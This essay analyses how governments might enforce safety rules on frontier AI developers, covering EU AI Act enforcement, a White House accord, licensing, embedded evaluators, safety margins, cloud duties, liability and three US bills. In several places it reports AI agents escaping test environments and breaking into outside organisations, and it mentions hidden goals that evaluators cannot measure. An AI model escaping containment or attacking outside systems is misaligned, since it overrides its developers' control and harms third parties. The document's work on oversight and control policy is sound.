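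Persuasion also helps the regulator find out whether a developer was unwilling, unable or mistaken. A company that made a mistake will probably correct it, and one that couldn't comply can explain what is missing. An unwilling company is more likely to stall or argue, which gives the regulator a reason to escalate. This doesn't always work, because a clever violator can apologise, fix the one breach the regulator found and continue with the rest. The regulator should therefore remember past breaches for some time before it trusts the company again.

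Officials who work closely with the companies they oversee can also become too sympathetic to them. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting public interest groups see the regulator's information, join the negotiations and go to court themselves. The Midas Project already does some of this work for AI, but it must rely on what developers publish.

Evidence on whether respectful treatment improves compliance is limited. Tena-Sánchez mentions studies of nursing homes, taxpayers and offenders, but concedes that their results are not very conclusive. He still thinks institutions should assume goodwill but prepare for its absence.

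### Does the ladder suit frontier AI?

The ladder works only if the company and the regulator expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose skipping an assessment saves a developer $10 million, and the regulator catches half of the skipped assessments. When it catches one, it sends outside testers to the developer's next six models, and each delay costs the developer $5 million. Skipping an assessment therefore costs $15 million on average, so the developer does the assessment. If the developer expects to release only three more models, the average cost falls to $7.5 million, which is less than it saves by skipping.

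Frontier AI meets this condition better than many industries. OSHA inspected far too rarely to build a relationship with a typical company, but a regulator with six developers can talk to all of them every month. But a developer that believes its next model will settle the race will care very little about what a regulator might do two models later.

Escalating from cooperation to sanctions also takes time. A regulator may need months to ask for documents, read them, issue a warning and wait for a reply. A developer that releases a model every two months could replace the disputed model twice before the regulator imposes a fine. Fixed deadlines for each step would help, as would a rule that a complaint about one model carries over to the next.

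The hardest condition to meet is that the regulator must be able to survive its early mistakes. Suppose each skipped assessment carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. A developer gets a friendly call the first time it skips one, a warning the second time, and a fine the third. The regulator takes its model away only after the fourth. By then, the chance that at least one skipped assessment has led to a catastrophe is about 8%. Most of that risk comes from escalating gradually, but the first 2% would remain even if the regulator took the model away after the first violation, because it would still be acting only after a violation.

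Braithwaite later described starting with cooperation as a presumption, which a regulator can set aside when the danger is grave enough. The choice can therefore depend on which duty the developer has breached. If a report is late, the regulator should telephone the developer. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, the regulator should be able to halt that kind of test the same day and talk to the developer afterwards.

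Such a halt doesn't have to accuse anyone. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, aviation authorities around the world grounded the model in March 2019, before investigators had determined who was at fault. A regulator could likewise stop a test because it is dangerous and decide later whether to impose a fine. Pettit's worries about insulting willing people apply much more to the fine than to the halt.

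### The EU's climb so far

The EU has escalated its enforcement in steps, roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Stan points out that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

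| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties begin, without enforcement |
| August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| By October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents voluntarily, and the Commission's AI Office finds them insufficient |
| October 2026 | The AI Office sends formal requests for information |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The Commission may open formal investigations, according to press reports |

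The requests followed the summer's incidents in which the two companies' agents broke into outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

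On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

Supporters can argue that this sequence gave companies time to learn the rules and gave the Commission a fair reason to become firmer. Virkkunen said AI must remain under human control and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". Independent experts advising the Commission have warned that leading companies are building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents may go unreported. If the experts are right, voluntary cooperation had already failed to give the Commission the information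 it needed.

The sequence has also been slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and five months later the Commission was still deciding whether to investigate. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may have less power over these incidents than its enforcement ladder suggests, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the resulting dispute.

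Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and says the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

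The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption is broad, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An escaped agent acts in the real world, though its developer never meant to test it there. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may stem from their "development", as well as from their sale or use. The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Developers could reply that it applies only to models already on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would put this question before a court.

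The answer affects how well persuasion will work. If Scannell is right, a developer can decline to answer the Commission's questions about in-house tests without risking a sanction. Bringing a case is also risky for the Commission, because a loss would show every developer that it has no sanctions for in-house testing. While the law remains uncertain, a cautious developer may cooperate rather than risk a sanction. The EU's legislators could settle the matter by amending the exemption so that it ends when a model reaches systems outside the developer's control.

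### The White House accord

The American approach so far relies almost entirely on the lowest step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of controls described in the White House accord of September 2026, a two-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed dates with a White House task force.

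| Promise | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they enter outside systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
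| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, since the public can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

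Supporters see the accord as a realistic beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said it set out expectations for the industry and argued that technological change had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The accord itself acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

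*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. Each company does have a reason to want its rivals to be careful, since one company's disaster could damage them all. But a company usually can't inspect a rival's tests, and the accord gives it no way to punish a rival for any problems it finds.

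Critics doubt that promises can withstand competition. In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The same article describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. If the report is accurate, some employees were willing to act on their concerns but lacked the power to do so. An appeal to the company's goodwill would have done little for them unless it changed who made the decision. The accord's board committee might help with this if employees can raise concerns with it.

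Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the audits have a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards for them. The question is still fair, because a weak audit could satisfy the accord if each company picks its own auditor and decides what to show it.

The public may not share the signatories' confidence either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

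Like Pettit's approach, the accord assumes that companies want to comply and gives them a chance to prove it, but it lacks his provision for those that don't. The US government has strong powers outside the accord. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither power is part of a known series of steps that begins when a company misses a deadline.

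Suppose an auditor reports in March that one company's controls don't work, and the company disagrees. In the EU, officials could follow a letter with a formal demand for documents, and could fine the company if it refused. Under the accord, the next step is another conversation. The White House would have a better chance of persuading the company if it announced in advance what it will do when a company still hasn't fixed a problem after, say, 60 days.

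## Can a rule protect the public even when developers break it?

Fines, audits and persuasion are meant to influence what a developer decides to do. A government can also try to limit the damage when a developer decides badly. It can require someone else's approval for a model, station its own staff inside the company, or set legal limits well below the point of danger. It can place duties on the developer's suppliers, or make the developer pay for harm even if it was careful. All of these measures put some burden on developers that would have behaved well anyway.

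### Prior approval

Under prior approval, skipping the safety tests gains a developer nothing, because a model without the regulator's permission stays off the market.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework, published by Blumenthal's office, that would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reports. Two years later they introduced a bill that would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

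A developer can still get around the rule by submitting a less dangerous model than the one it sells, or by changing the model after approval. If the law covers only release, the developer can use an unapproved model in-house. The rule also doesn't protect against theft of the model's weights.

Whether a rule protects the public depends largely on what happens when the regulator is late. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its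 evaluations on time.

Suppose six developers each submit a model every two months, for a total of 36 a year, and one team of testers can examine 12 a year. Three teams can just keep up, but two can examine only 24. If developers may release a model once the review deadline passes, a third of the models reach the public unexamined. A developer that wants to avoid examination could improve its chances by submitting in a busy month. If developers have to wait instead, 12 models are in the queue at the end of the year, enough to occupy both teams for six months. Understaffing the agency therefore harms the public under the first rule, and developers and their customers under the second.

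Even a punctual regulator delays releases somewhat. On the assumptions used earlier for a skipped assessment, a 20-day delay could cost a developer of Anthropic's size about $90 million. If all 36 releases lost that much, the total would be about $3.2 billion a year. The tests would be worth that if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about a third of a percentage point. The total is only a rough estimate of the cost to society, because rivals may gain some of what a delayed developer loses, and customers lose by waiting.

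### Evaluators inside the company

A licensing office sees a model when the developer submits it, but an evaluator working inside the company can see it during training. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. He wants the law to require them at every company.

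If nobody has scheduled the loss-of-control test, an evaluator who attends planning meetings may notice while there is still time to run it. Evaluators can also watch how the developer uses its models in-house. That is a large advantage over a release licence, which would not have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

A developer determined to cheat could still run a second project on computers the evaluators don't know about, or make the real decisions without them in the room. Honest evaluators will miss anything that nobody can measure, such as a hidden goal. They also need the authority to halt work, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

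Ten evaluators at each of six developers would cost $30 million a year if each evaluator cost $500,000. That is far less than the delays in the previous example would cost, and evaluators who follow a model from the start may also shorten the final review. For an honest developer, the greater drawback may be the risk to its secrets, since ten outsiders would know its unreleased methods and might later want jobs at a rival.

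People who work beside a company for years can also come to share its point of view. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks and found that its staff were often too deferential to them. Moving evaluators between developers every year or two would reduce this problem, though they would know each company less well.

### Safety margins

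A safety margin is the gap between a legal limit and the point where serious harm begins. American aviation rules, for example, generally require an aircraft's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load it should meet in service. With a large enough margin, a small breach does little harm, so the public's safety doesn't depend on perfect compliance.

Suppose a law limits how many hours an AI agent may work with internet access before somebody reviews its logs. Research suggests that an agent that has gone wrong becomes very hard to contain after 100 hours. Developers don't always keep to the limit, because reviewers are busy or a task is nearly finished. Out of 100 runs, 60 end at the limit, 30 go over it by 10%, nine by 25% and one by 60%.

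Lowering the limit to allow for the average overshoot of about 6% would still let 40 runs in every 100 pass the danger point, as many as with no margin. The limit would be 94 hours, since 94 plus 6% is about 100, but a run that goes 10% over that limit lasts 103 hours.

| Limit in hours | Runs per 100 that pass the danger point | Reviews needed for 6,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 |
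| 94 | 40 | 64 |
| 90 | 10 | 67 |
| 80 | 1 | 75 |
| 62 | 0 | 97 |

The right limit depends on how far the worst runs overshoot, which the average doesn't show. Lowering the limit from 90 to 80 requires one or two extra reviews for each dangerous run it prevents. Lowering it from 80 to 62 requires about 29. If a review costs $5,000, preventing one dangerous run through that second reduction costs about $145,000. This would be worth paying if one such run in 1,000 caused a billion-dollar accident, because each run would then do $1 million of harm on average.

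The margin also creates extra work for a developer that always stops on time. With a limit of 80 hours, it has to do 75 reviews instead of 60, even though it would have obeyed a limit of 100.

The calculation also requires a measurable danger point. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin, which the company dropped because its tests couldn't establish such a point. Hours, escapes and amounts of computing can at least be counted, but a margin for loss of control would currently be a guess.

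### How developers can use up a margin

The table assumes that developers aim for the legal limit. A developer that knows the limit is 80 hours and the danger point is 100 may decide that the last 20 hours are safe and aim for 100. If it then has its usual delays, 40 of every 100 runs will again pass the danger point. The margin no longer protects anyone, but a developer that obeys the limit still does 15 extra reviews. If the regulator lowers the limit to 64 hours, the obedient developer has to do 94 reviews, while the other can keep aiming for 100 hours.

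An organisation can also use up a margin without meaning to break a rule. On flights before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of a seal's radius, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the seals were never supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. A developer whose agents have often run for 95 hours without trouble could make the same mistake.

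A regulator would find it difficult to keep the danger point secret, because governments usually have to give reasons for their rules and developers may know more about the danger than the regulator does. It would do better to treat the 81st hour as a real breach and increase the fine with every further hour. If the danger point is uncertain, the regulator should say so, since a developer that doesn't know whether the danger starts at 85 hours or 150 has less reason to think it can safely use the margin.

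The law could also require software that cuts off the agent's internet access at 80 hours. Someone would have to disable the software to exceed the limit, so carelessness would rarely cause a breach, and a dishonest developer would find it hard to call one an accident.

### Duties on chip and cloud companies

Many frontier developers rent their chips from cloud companies. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer renting that many.

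The law could require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, report very large training runs and cut off a developer that defies an order to stop. The developer would then need another company's help to break the rule. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and covered certain chips and cloud computing services as well as frontier models.

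If a developer has a 10% chance of defying an order, and its cloud company independently has a 10% chance of helping it do so, the chance of both is 1%. But the two may not be independent. Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, and xAI has built its own data centres. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each of these cloud companies has a financial interest in a customer it would be policing.

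Suppliers may also fail in their own duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. A chip maker has little control over its chips after selling them, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

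Cloud companies can see how much computing power a customer uses, but not whether the customer tested a model carefully. Legal duties on cloud companies are therefore more useful for enforcing a halt or a limit on training than for improving safety tests. Most customers would notice little, because they rent far fewer chips than frontier developers do. But a law-abiding developer might have to reveal its training plans to a cloud company that is also its competitor.

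### Liability without fault

Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, as Fuller's builder does when he uses explosives. A court still has to decide whether the company's model caused the harm, but it doesn't have to decide what a proper safety test would have been, which is an advantage in a field with no settled tests.

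Suppose an AI agent earns its developer $30 million a year but causes outsiders an average of $40 million in harm a year, even when the developer takes all reasonable precautions. Under negligence law, the developer owes nothing and keeps selling the agent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year, so it has a reason to restrict the agent, withdraw it or look for a precaution nobody has tried. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can affect how much of a risky activity people do as well as how carefully they do it.

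Strict liability can also lead a developer to withdraw a useful product. If customers gained $200 million a year from the agent, society would lose that benefit, although the developer might be able to keep offering the agent by raising its price. Strict liability also makes careful developers pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, which the victims would otherwise pay for.

Liability is weakest against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the developer can pay, and compulsory insurance would cover only part of the rest. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. A developer could make that harder by keeping poor logs, so the law might presume that its model was responsible if logs are missing.

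In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that use several of these designs, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in how much they leave to the developer.

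| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Allowed unless the government intervenes | Requires approval | Must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
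| What the design implies about developers | They can manage their own risks if outsiders check | They shouldn't decide alone whether a model is ready | They may fail even before release, and their models may harm outsiders in ways nobody intended |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several of the subjects it covers, but the revised version would allow stronger state laws.

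Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would write and follow their own frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements, and undergo yearly audits. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

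The verifier's standard is less strict than it sounds. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. The public would bear most of that risk, even though much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers.

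Verifiers would have a strong reason to be careful, because they could lose their licence if a model they had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. Some might protect themselves by recommending more changes than a model needs.

The July bill also covers developers that won't cooperate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or in-house use for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for most other breaches. In the earlier example, the developer gained a little over $4.6 million a day by releasing early, so a daily fine of $10 million could deter it, but $1 million would not.

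These powers need a capable office, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the July bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered" one. It also points out that officials could raise the thresholds for which models and developers the law covers, but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, Congress would have to pass another law to cover a small company with a dangerous model.

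Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act keeps a model off the market unless it is approved, so the developer loses when the evidence is unclear. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the burden is instead on the Secretary, who has to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer challenges it, and the order expires unless the Secretary renews it. Unclear evidence may be common, because nobody can yet measure loss of control reliably.

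The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, place the least trust in developers. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had similarly urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

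The draft applies to models before developers use them in-house, as well as before release. It also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text requires no proof of carelessness, a company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages by showing that a developer's agents had attacked it.

SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think its powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such limits could act as a safety margin by giving evaluators time to find a problem before a much stronger model arrives. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the measures would not start for 18 months, enough time for a developer that releases a model every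 two months to release nine.

### Objections and replies

Officials with a veto may become too cautious, because people blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a useful product they delayed. For example, patients may never know that a delayed model could have helped make a medical discovery that would have benefited them. The regulator can shorten delays by starting its evaluation during training, and the legislature can fund enough testers, perhaps by charging developers.

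Better staffing won't prevent every mistake. Suppose one of the 36 models submitted each year is dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. In an average year, the regulator would block 3.5 safe models and 0.8 dangerous ones, so about four in five blocked models would be safe. It would also approve one dangerous model every five years on average, and customers might trust that model more because of the government's approval.

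Supporters can reply that the regulator can retest a blocked model and release it later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Developers still need a quick appeal, and approval shouldn't excuse them from monitoring a model after release.

Foreign rivals are a more serious problem for some of these rules than for others. A 20-day wait before release costs a developer sales, but it can continue its research. A developer with an eight-month technical lead over foreign companies could keep most of that lead, however many models went through the process. Limits on in-house use or on the growth of capabilities could slow the research itself. If they slowed it by 20%, the developer would lose about 2.4 months of its lead every year, and all eight months in a little over three years.

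A government could relax those limits as the lead shrank, or try to get other countries to adopt them. It can also require foreign companies to get approval before selling models in its market, though it would struggle to stop people downloading a model released abroad. Some of the same rules may protect the lead, since an evaluator who finds weak security could prevent a rival from stealing a model.

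Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Established companies can also benefit from overly strict rules, because a $1 million audit is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but could keep a new competitor out.

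Legislators can apply the most expensive duties only to the largest developers, as the July version of FRONTIER does. The 2023 Senate framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. FRONTIER's verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether they were. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, so verifiers might compete for clients by being less demanding.
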